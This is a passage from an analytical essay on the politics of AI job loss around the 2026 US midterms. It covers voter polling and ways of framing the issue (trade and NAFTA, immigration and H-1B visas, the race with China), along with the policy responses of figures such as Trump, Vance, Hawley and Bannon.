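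These controls show that party probably doesn't cause the difference in use, but the difference can still matter politically. The workers most exposed to AI lean Democratic, and their representatives will hear from them. Brookings also attributes the link between party and exposure to the jobs people hold, yet it describes exposed workers in Democratic counties as potential flashpoints for economic anxiety.

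Fear of losing one's own job has followed a different course. The study's first version, from February 2026, put it at 14.1% among Democrats and 13.1% among Republicans, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The revised abstract reports that a gap of 4.2 percentage points had emerged by the first quarter of 2026, and that this was the only party difference that education and occupation could not explain. It does not report which party was more worried, but it was probably Democrats, who had the slightly higher figure before and express more worry about AI in other polls. The gap comes from a single quarter. If it lasts, party will have started to shape how people see the risk to their own jobs, which it had not clearly done in 2025.

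### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In the spring of 2026 Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, but also reported that AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In an April survey of senior congressional aides by Punchbowl News (2026), 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

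By the autumn AI had risen further but still wasn't a leading issue. In polling by Navigator Research, a progressive project, the share naming AI as a priority rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September. Respondents could name several issues, and 60% named the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% healthcare. Navigator's figures and Shor's ranking can't be read as a single trend, because a rank also depends on which other issues are listed and how close their shares are. AI could double its share and climb only a few places.

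Polls from the last weeks of the campaign put other issues at the top:

- In October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, according to Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, a Pew report.
- Gallup's list, which Saad published on 29 October, was led by the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.
- About eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war, as Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

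On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues, including healthcare, immigration, the war and AI.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. This is poor evidence that people voted over jobs, because the public's main objections to data centres concern electricity bills and water.

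A question's format can make AI look far more important than these rankings suggest. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents could say this without ranking AI above any other issue. The question also combines regulation with job protection, so the result can't distinguish voters who want dangerous models tested from those who want layoffs stopped.

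However, the rankings may understate fear of AI job loss. The Ohio clerk might well tick "jobs and the economy" and leave "artificial intelligence" blank, because she wants work. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system rigged against them. The analyst Noah Daponte-Smith expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, adding to worries about the economy without dominating the campaign. If they are right, some of the 44% who named jobs and the economy were thinking partly of AI. But some of the 16% who named AI were presumably thinking of children's chatbots or the power grid, which would make the rankings overstate fear of job loss.

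In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?*, Andy Hall argued that Americans outside the technology industry did not yet care about AI. He pointed out that they had disliked social media for ten years without any meaningful political action. He predicted a real populist backlash once unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people blamed AI. Since then, AI has become more important to voters while new claims for unemployment benefit were at record lows, so people evidently started paying more attention without a rise in unemployment. Hall could fairly reply that 16% falls short of the backlash he predicted.

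### Whether talking about AI mobilises anyone

Politicians may have left the issue alone because raising it gains them nothing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. In the comparison group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Fear of job loss was therefore widespread well before employers began to cite AI in large numbers of layoffs. Since then, the importance people give the issue has changed more than the number who hold the fear. Few respondents knew much about the technology. When offered money to pick the correct description of how language models work from three options, 24% chose the right answer, prediction, compared with the one in three expected from random guessing.

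The researchers then had most respondents read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, assigned at random, while a comparison group read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, he or she forecast fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some promotion of AI and some protection for workers. Respondents who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could go on.

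Everyone was then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org, whose texts matched the three statements. In the comparison group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The statements changed those shares as follows:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
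|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, holds for the optimistic and balanced statements. The experiment does not establish it for the pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what a candidate worried about job losses would say. People who read that statement were more likely to want intervention and 12 points more likely to give job losses as a reason, but they were no more willing to sign anything. The experiment therefore gives a candidate no reason to think that warning about AI job losses either discourages supporters or mobilizes them.

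The two statements that did reduce willingness both offered some hope, and people who have just read that things may turn out well could feel less need to act. This can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced statement mainly made people less willing to sign the optimistic petition.

Nearly 43% of all the survey's respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The drop shows how little people do about AI after saying they will. It can't show that politicians put them off, because both figures include people who read no statement and the researchers could not match signatures to statements. Inconvenience may explain some of the drop, since the link to Change.org came only at the end of the survey, when many respondents were probably tired of it. But signing a petition is less trouble than voting, and only about one in fourteen of those who said they would sign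 did so.

### What the 2026 campaign changes

Battiston and colleagues set out to explain why parties were not campaigning on AI. By autumn 2026 candidates were doing so, so the paper's starting point is out of date. Its findings may hold up better, but several depend on conditions that a real campaign changes.

The invented politician in the experiment had no party. His statements tended to weaken the opinions people already held, so the pessimistic one mainly affected optimists, and the public became slightly less polarised overall. But the statements increased polarisation among people in occupations highly exposed to AI. When voters hear the same warning from a Democrat and a rebuttal from Trump, they also learn which side they are supposed to be on. The 22-point party gap over the speed of AI development is what we would expect if that had begun to happen.

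Respondents also read their statement only once. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of them in December 2024 and January 2025, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. This is little evidence of what a long campaign could do, since campaigns repeat their message for months, but it suggests that a single speech or advertisement won't achieve much.

Messages about AI may affect how people vote even though they did not affect petition signing. Blue Rose pooled survey experiments on more than a thousand political videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics. Blue Rose measured which party people preferred after watching, while Battiston and colleagues measured willingness to act, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. An AI message could win over people who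 already planned to vote without increasing turnout. Blue Rose is also a Democratic firm, and a preference stated minutes after a video may fade as quickly as the effects in the earlier experiment did.

The sample script in its slides includes the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. That goes far beyond Dario Amodei's warning about half of entry-level office jobs. A candidate who uses this line may gain votes, but forecasts this extreme are the most likely to prove wrong and discredit other warnings about AI.

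## AI job loss described as a trade problem

A candidate can warn about AI job losses without predicting their number by pointing to losses that voters remember. Candidates usually cite the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which began removing most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. Few American politicians now defend it. In June 2026 a White House spokesman and the president of the United Steelworkers both called it a "disaster" in a report posted by Representative Sykes's office (2026).

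Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, compared AI to NAFTA at an April 2026 press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders, the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs* reports. He said NAFTA's supporters had promised millions of jobs, a better standard of living and retraining for anyone who lost out, but workers got the Rust Belt instead. Now, he said, "the same greedy corporate power brokers" were telling workers that AI would be good for them. In this trade frame, elites promise gains for everyone, workers bear the losses and the government fails to protect them. The frame doesn't require blaming foreigners, and Fain blamed American executives instead.

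Some Republicans make much the same argument. In *The Promise of Pro-Labor Conservatism*, Senator Hawley blames his own party for trade deals that he says sent 4 million good jobs to China. He told the Teamsters union in June 2026 that no amount of profit justifies treating workers as disposable, according to his office's *Hawley Addresses Teamsters Convention*. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he argues that the country can't leave decisions about AI to venture capitalists and engineers in Palo Alto.

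In Ohio, Sherrod Brown had opposed trade deals since NAFTA, a record his campaign described in *Sherrod Fights For Workers, Stands Against Bad Trade Deals* (2024). In *What Husted thinks about robots taking your job* (2026), Brown promoted an advertisement accusing Jon Husted, his opponent for the Senate, of saying that robots would replace Ohio's jobs and that this was "not a bad thing". Critics of NAFTA made the same charge against its supporters, that they accepted other people's job losses for the sake of progress.

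### Why the losers go uncompensated

The economic case for free trade always accepted that some people would lose, but held that the winners would gain more than the losers lost, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This reasoning also applies to software.

Suppose the Ohio insurer employs forty clerks at $60,000 each, a payroll of $2.4 million a year. Either the software or the contractor in Manila can do their work for $400,000, saving the insurer $2 million. If the clerks all find new jobs at $45,000, each loses a quarter of their pay, for a total of $600,000 a year. The insurer could make up that loss and still keep $1.4 million, but it doesn't have to. If it passes the whole saving on to a million policyholders, each pays $2 a year less, which few will notice, while each clerk still earns $15,000 less.

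This part of the comparison holds best. Fortune (2025) also compared the AI debate to the free trade debate, in which economists, executives and investors had all predicted long-run benefits. Fain's complaint about retraining has a basis too. The federal programme for people who lost jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, reached only a minority of them, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. It never covered people who lost jobs to machines, so workers displaced by AI would start with less protection than workers displaced by NAFTA had.

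His numbers are weaker, since most economists think NAFTA itself eliminated far fewer than the "millions of jobs" he describes. They attribute more of the factory losses to Chinese imports after 2001 and to automation. Voters tend to remember NAFTA, Chinese imports and automation as one event, which is partly why the comparison is so useful to a speaker.

### Preemption as the new NAFTA

Voters could look up who had voted for NAFTA, but Congress never voted for language models, so it is harder for politicians to blame anyone for them. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing NAFTA to preemption, which does require a decision in Washington.

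Perriello was the Democratic candidate in Virginia's Fifth District, a Trump-leaning seat he had held years before. The Augusta Free Press describes towns in his part of the state that lost their employers and the tax revenue from them, and have struggled for decades to replace both. Perriello writes that he had planned not to mention AI for the first few months of his campaign, to build trust first by talking about groceries, rent and healthcare. But voters asked him about AI at every event in his first week.

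People who go to a candidate's events are unusually interested in politics, so this is weak evidence about the district, and few Americans were naming AI as a priority at the time. But Perriello evidently believed it. Fifteen days before the election, he spent an evening at a town hall on AI data centres with about a dozen people in a county library (Baratta, 2026, *Can Tom Perriello Win Back His Old Seat, 18 Years Later?*).

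Preemption resembles NAFTA in one way. Critics of trade agreements objected that they limited what elected governments could do at home, and preemption limits what states can do. But the comparison is weak as an account of job loss. NAFTA made it cheaper to move a factory to Mexico. A preemption law would not make the insurer's software cheaper. If Congress rejected the law, the insurer could still replace its clerks in almost every state, because the state laws at stake mostly require notices and disclosures.

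### What a tariff can't reach

In a layoff experiment by Baccini and colleagues, Americans reacted more strongly to offshoring than to automation, perhaps because offshoring benefits someone abroad, such as the Mexican worker who gets a job when a factory moves to Mexico. When software takes over a clerk's work, nobody else gets the job, so there is no job to bring home, and the computers that do the work may be in the next county.

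Job losses from AI will probably also fall in different places than losses from imports did. Imports hit towns that depended on one industry, such as furniture or textiles, and when the plant closed, the shops lost their customers. The office work exposed to AI is more concentrated in cities, and a city that loses an insurer's claims department usually has other employers. But the losses could come faster, because factories abroad took years to build, while every insurer in the country could buy the same software in the same year. AI may therefore ruin fewer towns than imports did but cause a sharper rise in national unemployment.

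A tariff would do very little for the clerk. If Congress put a 50% tax on outsourced services, the price of the Manila contractor would rise from $400,000 to $600,000, and the insurer would give all the work to the software. Even a 500% tax, which would make the contractor as expensive as the forty clerks, would not get them rehired while the software still cost $400,000. The software would not be imported if an American company trained and ran it in the United States. A tariff on imported chips would raise its price, but even at double the price it would cost the insurer $1.6 million a year less than the clerks.

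The US government could tax AI in more ways than it can tax imports. It can't tax the profits of a factory in Shenzhen, only the goods when they arrive, and American importers and their customers pay most of that tax. With AI, the employer, the developer and the data centre are usually all within US jurisdiction, so the government could tax any of them and give the money to displaced workers.

Governments have often done the reverse and offered data centres tax breaks to attract them. Brown blames Husted for $2.5 billion of these tax breaks in Ohio. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, includes a bill on disclosing data-centre tax arrangements and criticises subsidies for projects that push their costs onto communities and taxpayers. States compete for data centres, so a state that taxed them heavily might lose them to a neighbour, a problem that a federal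 tax would avoid.

### Trump and the dockworkers

Donald Trump has opposed automation at least once, when he could present it as something foreign companies were doing to Americans. In October 2024, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. The strike led to an agreement to raise pay 62% over six years, but their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, was still fighting the employers over automated gates, cranes and container trucks.

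On 12 December Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders at his Mar-a-Lago estate. Afterwards he posted that the money saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers" (Boak 2024, *Trump tells dockworkers union facing expiring contract that ports shouldn’t install more*). He wrote that foreign companies had made a fortune from access to American markets and should hire Americans instead of "sending those profits back to foreign countries".

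The employers' group did include the US arm of China's COSCO and a terminal company owned by Denmark's Maersk, according to Grainews' *Tentative labour deal heads off US port disruption; Trump credited*. But an automated crane replaces the same number of workers whatever its owner's nationality. FreightWaves' *Trump backs ILA in port labor standoff* notes that the union had often complained about foreign employers, so Trump was repeating the union's argument.

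The two sides reached a tentative deal in January 2025, and union members ratified it in February with nearly 99% in favour. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced "full protections against automation", but the terms were more of a compromise. Wiseman (2025) reports in *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* that the contract rules out full automation but gives ports more room to introduce new technology if they also hire workers. According to FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding strike*, employers may add semi-automated machinery if they guarantee union jobs tied to it.

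The union gave Trump "full credit" for the agreement. *Despite Biden Labor Secretary Su's key role, ILA president credits Trump*, an article in the left-wing outlet People's World, says that he had nothing to do with it and that Julie Su, President Biden's acting labor secretary, brokered it. Trump can't have won the pay rise, which came out of the October strike. He may well have helped on automation, since the employers settled within a month of his post. The employers also praised him, but shipping companies have good reason to flatter an incoming president.

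The dockworkers had advantages that the Ohio clerk lacks. They could stop much of the country's trade by walking out, and a second strike would have started days before Trump took office. Their employers were also partly foreign. The clerk has no union, her employer is American, and the company that made the software probably is too. Trump sympathized with the dockworkers but has not proposed limits on AI to help people in her position.

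Boak also raises the objection that if the union got what it wanted, shippers could move cargo to automated ports elsewhere, such as one Mexico was building, and American dockworkers would lose work anyway.

### The race with China as a jobs argument

Supporters of rapid AI development argue that if the United States holds back, China will not, and Americans across the economy will lose the jobs and power that come with leading in AI. This argument still describes job loss as a trade problem, with foreigners taking what belongs to American workers, but it presents AI companies as the workers' allies.

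At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. He also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He had opened the speech by claiming more than a million new private-sector jobs and boasting of the regulations he had removed (Roll Call, *Factbase Transcripts*). Trump had linked AI to the economy more directly in a November 2025 post, which said AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "hottest" in the world and called for preemption (Center for American Progress, 2025).

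Senator Husted said in his office's *Husted joins bill to help small businesses utilize AI* (2026) that America must lead in AI to achieve "national security and economic dominance". Ohio's voters therefore heard both versions of the trade frame in one Senate race. Some Democrats also use the China version. Representative Liccardo's office's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) accepts that automation will eliminate jobs and calls for policies to address the losses, but argues that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

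This works as an argument about jobs for companies with foreign competitors. If Congress stopped American software firms from using the best models, foreign firms that used them could undercut the Americans, who would lose customers and then lay people off. The argument doesn't work for the clerk's employer, because a Chinese company can't sell home insurance in Ohio without a licence. A slower rollout there would cost policyholders some money but wouldn't send any jobs to China.

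Winning the race would not help her much either, because she loses her job whether the software comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Supporters of the race can answer that a richer America will create other jobs, and it may. But Fain says workers heard the same promise of shared gains about NAFTA. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that at the same press conference Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous".

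Some people who want the United States to beat China in AI also want rules for it. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that the United States will lose if people don't trust American AI enough to use it, and that Congress should therefore set federal standards before it considers overriding state laws. The industry is divided. Ten days before Trump's speech, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators full access. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown.

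### Protection from companies or freedom for them

People who compare AI to NAFTA mostly want protection from companies, such as job guarantees, notice of layoffs and money for displaced workers, and they want states to remain free to require these things. None of this involves testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The comparison helps frontier-risk laws mainly as a side effect, when a legislator who remembers NAFTA opposes a preemption bill for that reason, and the bill would also have overridden California's frontier-risk law, SB 53.

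The bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt or slow data centre construction would also restrain frontier developers, though it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. It would also divide the unions. Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the AI industry. Those whose members build data centres have an obvious reason, since the industry gives their members work. Warner deliberately combined job loss and frontier safety in his July 2026 proposals, which include both a fund for displaced workers and mandatory safety tests before a model's release (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

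The China argument bears much more directly on frontier-risk laws than on layoff-notice rules, because frontier-risk laws bind the companies that are supposed to win the race. Someone who worries about China can tolerate a layoff notice, which costs a leading developer almost nothing, but will find it harder to accept a safety test that might delay the developer's best model. The AI industry's choice of political targets is consistent with this. Its super PAC, Leading the Future, defends AI's growth as critical to countering China. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the group first went after Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman whose RAISE Act sets safety standards for AI. Bores replied that the industry wanted "unbridled control over the American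 worker", so he defended a safety law partly by talking about work.

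## AI job loss described as an immigration problem

Steve Bannon, Alex Karp and J. D. Vance have all used AI to argue for less immigration, but they disagree about what AI does to American workers. Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the broadcast *War Room*, says employers replace Americans with both AI and foreigners. Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, says AI will end most countries' need for mass immigration. Vice President Vance says cheap foreign labour stops companies from automating when they should. Bannon is hostile to the AI industry, while Karp and Vance welcome its products, so a politician can't easily adopt all three positions.

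### Skilled visas and AI

Much of the American dispute concerns the H-1B, a temporary visa that Congress created in 1990 for skilled foreign workers. Technology firms dominate the programme, but OPB's *Trump’s new $100K fee on H-1B visas will hurt the tech companies* (2025) also lists JPMorgan Chase and Walmart among the big sponsors, along with staffing firms that place software engineers at other companies. Employers say the visas bring in scarce skills, while critics say they bring in cheaper programmers.

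In December 2024, visas for skilled foreign workers divided Trump's supporters. Several influencers had attacked him for choosing Sriram Krishnan, an Indian American technology executive, as an adviser on AI. The entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy answered that American culture had "venerated mediocrity over excellence" and that the country needed skilled workers from abroad, according to Mediaite's *Bannon Rages At ‘On The Spectrum’ Tech Billionaires*. Elon Musk took Ramaswamy's side. Bannon called the visas a "scam", The Daily Beast reports, while Trump said he supported them. The quarrel was about who should get jobs at technology companies, with little discussion of how those companies' products would affect other people's jobs.

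Bannon linked AI job loss to immigration on 6 November 2025, two days after Democrats had won a series of elections. Griffing's *Bannon Says Trump Is Focused On Affordability Crisis, Calls to ‘Deport’ H-1Bs* quotes him warning that junior office and technology jobs could be "completely wiped out and eviscerated". He said young people would never find work "between artificial intelligence and importing cheap labor". His "number one" remedy was to deport people who had come on what he called visa scams. The same day, he said of the AI industry's leaders that he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything" (Media Matters, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”*, 2025). He has also sought allies on the left against these companies. But employers would still have AI software if every H-1B worker were deported, and those that lost programmers would have more reason to use it.

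### What Trump's visa orders leave out

Trump had already restricted the visas by then. His proclamation of 19 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), required a $100,000 payment with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The proclamation, which never mentions AI, says the visas have made it harder for graduates to find technology jobs, and cites unemployment of 6.1% among recent computer science graduates and 7.5% among computer engineers. It also describes companies that laid off Americans while hiring from abroad, including one that won approval for over 5,000 H-1B workers around the time it announced more than 15,000 layoffs.

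Payroll records studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that recent computer science graduates are also among the people AI is most likely to have hurt. Visas and AI are therefore competing explanations for the same unemployment. Congress has capped most new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year since the mid-2000s. A steady inflow could have held down Americans' prospects throughout that period, but it can't easily explain why those prospects got worse after 2022. The proclamation's best evidence of harm is an estimate that 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in computer science in 2001 without foreign recruits.

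On 18 September 2026, during the midterm campaign, Trump signed another order, *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (Trump, 2026). He told officials to consider whether an employer applying for H-1B workers had laid off similar American workers in the past year or planned to. According to the order, technology employers laid off between 800,000 and 1.3 million Americans from 2022 through 2026. Many employers had by then named AI as a reason for layoffs, but this order doesn't mention AI either.

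The order could still count against companies that replace people with AI, because it covers layoffs regardless of the reason. If a software firm replaced 500 American programmers with AI and then applied for visas for a few specialists in the same line of work, officials would have to take the 500 layoffs into account. The order wouldn't help the Ohio clerk, because clerks and programmers do different work. Her employer could lay her off and still bring in foreign programmers to maintain the software that replaced her.

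The fee might not produce many jobs for Americans either. Trump's order puts the pay gap between H-1B workers and comparable Americans at $9,000 to $20,000 a year. Over the three years that a first H-1B visa usually lasts, an employer would save $27,000 to $60,000 per worker, which is less than the $100,000 fee. Employers who wanted the visas only for cheap labour would presumably stop applying. They could then hire Americans at the higher wage, but they could also send the work abroad or give more of it to AI. Some large users of the visas, including Google's parent company Alphabet, have moved to expand in India as the rules have tightened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

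The fee also has large exemptions. Employers owe nothing for renewals or for hiring foreign students already in the country, and BNN Bloomberg notes that many new H-1B workers come from that group. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the fee was an unlawful tax and blocked the government from collecting it. The government appealed, and Trump extended the fee to September 2027 anyway. His administration has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, as The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports.

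### Machines in place of immigrants

On 20 January 2026, Karp told the World Economic Forum in Davos, a yearly meeting of executives and political leaders, that every country would have "more than enough jobs" for its own citizens, above all for people who had learned a trade. He said this made it hard to imagine why a country should have large-scale immigration, except for people with a very specialized skill. Karp's company, Palantir, sells software to the US immigration authorities and AI tools to companies, so he has a business interest in what he says about both immigration and AI.

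News reports gave opposite accounts of why Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, thinks AI will end the need for large-scale immigration. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) reported that AI would displace so many jobs that countries wouldn't need immigrants. SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO says AI will eliminate the need for mass immigration* (2026) reported that countries wouldn't need immigrants because AI would leave so many jobs available. Both could be right if Karp meant that AI will eliminate office jobs and that the people who held them will move into manual and technical work that immigrants might otherwise have done. Karp, who has a doctorate in philosophy, used himself as an example of someone AI could displace.

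If AI job loss is treated as an immigration problem, an Ohio clerk's layoff becomes a reason to refuse a visa to a foreign electrician. That argument works only if the clerk can become an electrician and wants to. If she can't, Ohio will be short of an electrician and she will still be out of work. Language models also do little of the physical work that many immigrants do. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that Trump is raising the number of H-2B visas, which are for seasonal work outside farming, to offset some of the effects of his immigration restrictions.

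The same article, whose politics differ from Karp's, still predicts that AI will make the politics of immigration worse. The strongest case for a liberal immigration policy is that a larger workforce benefits the economy. If employers need fewer workers of all kinds, that case weakens, and supporters of immigration will have to rely on arguments that persuade fewer people.

Parties outside the United States had made a similar proposal earlier. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec that proposed to meet labour shortages with robots and automation instead of immigrants. The idea also has support in Japan. Where workers are scarce, a robot may fill a job that no citizen was going to do, so citizens need not lose anything. Karp's version is harder to sell to voters, because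 citizens have to lose their office jobs before they can replace the immigrants. Magistro and colleagues warned in December 2024 that the Republican Party might take up the idea to attract voters worried about jobs or cultural change. Karp, an American executive, voiced it in a speech thirteen months later, but that does not make it party policy.

### Cheap labour as a drug

Vance spoke to technology founders and investors on 18 March 2025 at a conference organized by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He called cheap labour a "crutch" that inhibits innovation and a "drug" to which too many American firms became addicted (Vance 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*). A firm that can get cheap workers, by moving a factory abroad or hiring immigrants, has less reason to invent or buy a better machine. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director,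 took up the argument a month later. He cited Vance on the American tradition of extending what workers can do, and contrasted that tradition with unrestricted immigration and cheap labour (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*).

Suppose a machine that sorts hotel laundry costs $40,000 a year and does the work of one person. A hotel that can hire someone for $35,000 won't buy it. If a cut in immigration pushes the wage up to $45,000, the hotel will buy the machine. Productivity rises, as Vance wants, but the job an American might have taken at the higher wage is gone. Vance accepted this about fast food, noting that a higher minimum wage is said to bring more ordering kiosks to McDonald's and saying that companies innovating without cheap labour is "a good thing".

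Something like this happened on American farms after the US government closed the bracero programme at the end of 1964. The programme had admitted hundreds of thousands of Mexican farm workers, and the government ended it partly in the hope of raising Americans' wages. The economist Michael Clemens and two colleagues later found that farm wages grew no faster in the states that had relied on these workers than in the states that had not. Growers had switched to machines where they could, for example to harvest tomatoes, or changed what they grew. This supports Vance's claim that restricting immigration speeds up automation, but it is also evidence against the idea that the restriction raises pay.

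Vance's own evidence is weaker. He said productivity had stagnated in countries that imported cheap labour, such as Canada and Britain, and called the connection "very direct". But the United States also admitted millions of immigrants in those years, and its productivity grew faster. He also said there was "too much fear" of AI replacing jobs, and gave the example of the cash machine, which he said had made bank tellers more productive and better paid. The number of tellers did grow for decades after cash machines arrived, because banks opened more branches, but it has fallen sharply since about 2010 as customers switched to banking on their phones.

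Like Vance, Magistro and her co-authors argue in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that immigration limits would raise labour costs and so push companies to use more AI. They see this as a danger because it could hasten the layoffs that voters wanted to prevent. Vance expects innovation to make workers more productive and so raise their wages, but the article recommends retraining and income support for displaced workers in case it doesn't.

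### A coalition with two views of AI

NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* treats the speech as an attempt to repair the split over technology between Musk's side and Bannon's. Vance called himself a proud member of "both tribes" and said that workers and innovators had the same enemy, an economic order driven by demand for cheap labour. He also showed some sympathy for the populist side, recalling a Silicon Valley dinner where he asked a chief executive what would replace the sense of purpose people get from their jobs. The man answered "Digital, fully immersive gaming".

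His solution works best for illegal immigration, the main immigration issue he addressed, because investors in robotics and laid-off factory workers can both support a closed border. It works less well for skilled visas, which he did not discuss. According to Fortune (2025), Bannon objected that technology firms were depriving American workers of opportunities. Musk and Ramaswamy defended the visas as a way to recruit global talent. Programmers on H-1B visas also build automation, so keeping them out might delay some of the innovation Vance promised.

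The coalition also disagrees about AI itself. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, lists Bannon and Senator Hawley among the Republicans opposed to AI, and Vance, Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen among those in favour. He is describing politicians, donors and activists, and cautions that ordinary voters may divide differently. In his account, the Republicans who favour AI have the advantage of donors and direct access to the White House.

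Trump has given each side something by restricting visas, as Bannon wanted, and leaving AI developers lightly regulated, as the investors wanted. This bargain may last as long as people blame visas for the shortage of entry-level jobs. If they come to blame AI, visa limits will no longer satisfy them, and the two sides will argue about AI itself. Opposition to immigration is therefore a poor guide to how a Republican will vote on frontier-risk legislation. Someone who shares Bannon's distrust of AI companies might support safety tests, while someone who shares Vance's view of innovation would probably see them as another obstacle to it.

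### Support for immigration limits as a response to AI

The Foreign Affairs article draws on the researchers' November 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians, which offers some evidence that voters connect the two issues. They wrote 81 scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed prices and employment. In one, smartphones became 50% cheaper while a quarter of factory jobs disappeared and data science jobs grew by a quarter. Each respondent saw four scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring, and rated possible responses from 1, strong opposition, to 5, strong support. *The Coming AI Backlash* gives these averages:

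| Response | All respondents | US Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worker retraining | About 4 | About 3.5 |
| Immigration restrictions | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Trade restrictions | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Regulation came second overall. The article says Republicans favoured immigration restrictions most, but it also says, inconsistently, that respondents of every party put retraining first.

These averages include people with no fear of AI, and the article does not separate the AI scenarios from the offshoring ones. Many Republicans would have supported immigration limits without reading any scenario, particularly in late 2023, when crossings at the Mexican border were near a record. In the same survey, people who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to want immigration limits, which is better evidence but only a correlation. Wu's experiments, which the article cites, come closer to showing cause, since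 Republicans grew more hostile to immigrants after reading that robots threatened jobs.

A government can also restrict immigration more easily than it can retrain people. Retraining usually needs a new law and a lot of money, and takes years to show results, while deportations seldom need a new law and officials can count them. Trump also avoided Congress when he imposed the H-1B fee by proclamation, and it took effect two days later. But because Congress had not approved the fee, employers could challenge it as an unlawful tax, and within nine months a judge had stopped the government from collecting it.

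## Basic income and the conservative case against job-loss warnings

A universal basic income (UBI) would give the Ohio clerk money directly, which a tariff or a visa cut would not. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held elected office, built his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination around a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month with no conditions. He argued that automation had already eliminated about four million factory jobs, many of them in the Midwestern states that then elected Trump, and that truck drivers, shop assistants and call-centre staff were next. Unlike most politicians of the time, he told voters that machines, not immigrants, had taken the jobs.

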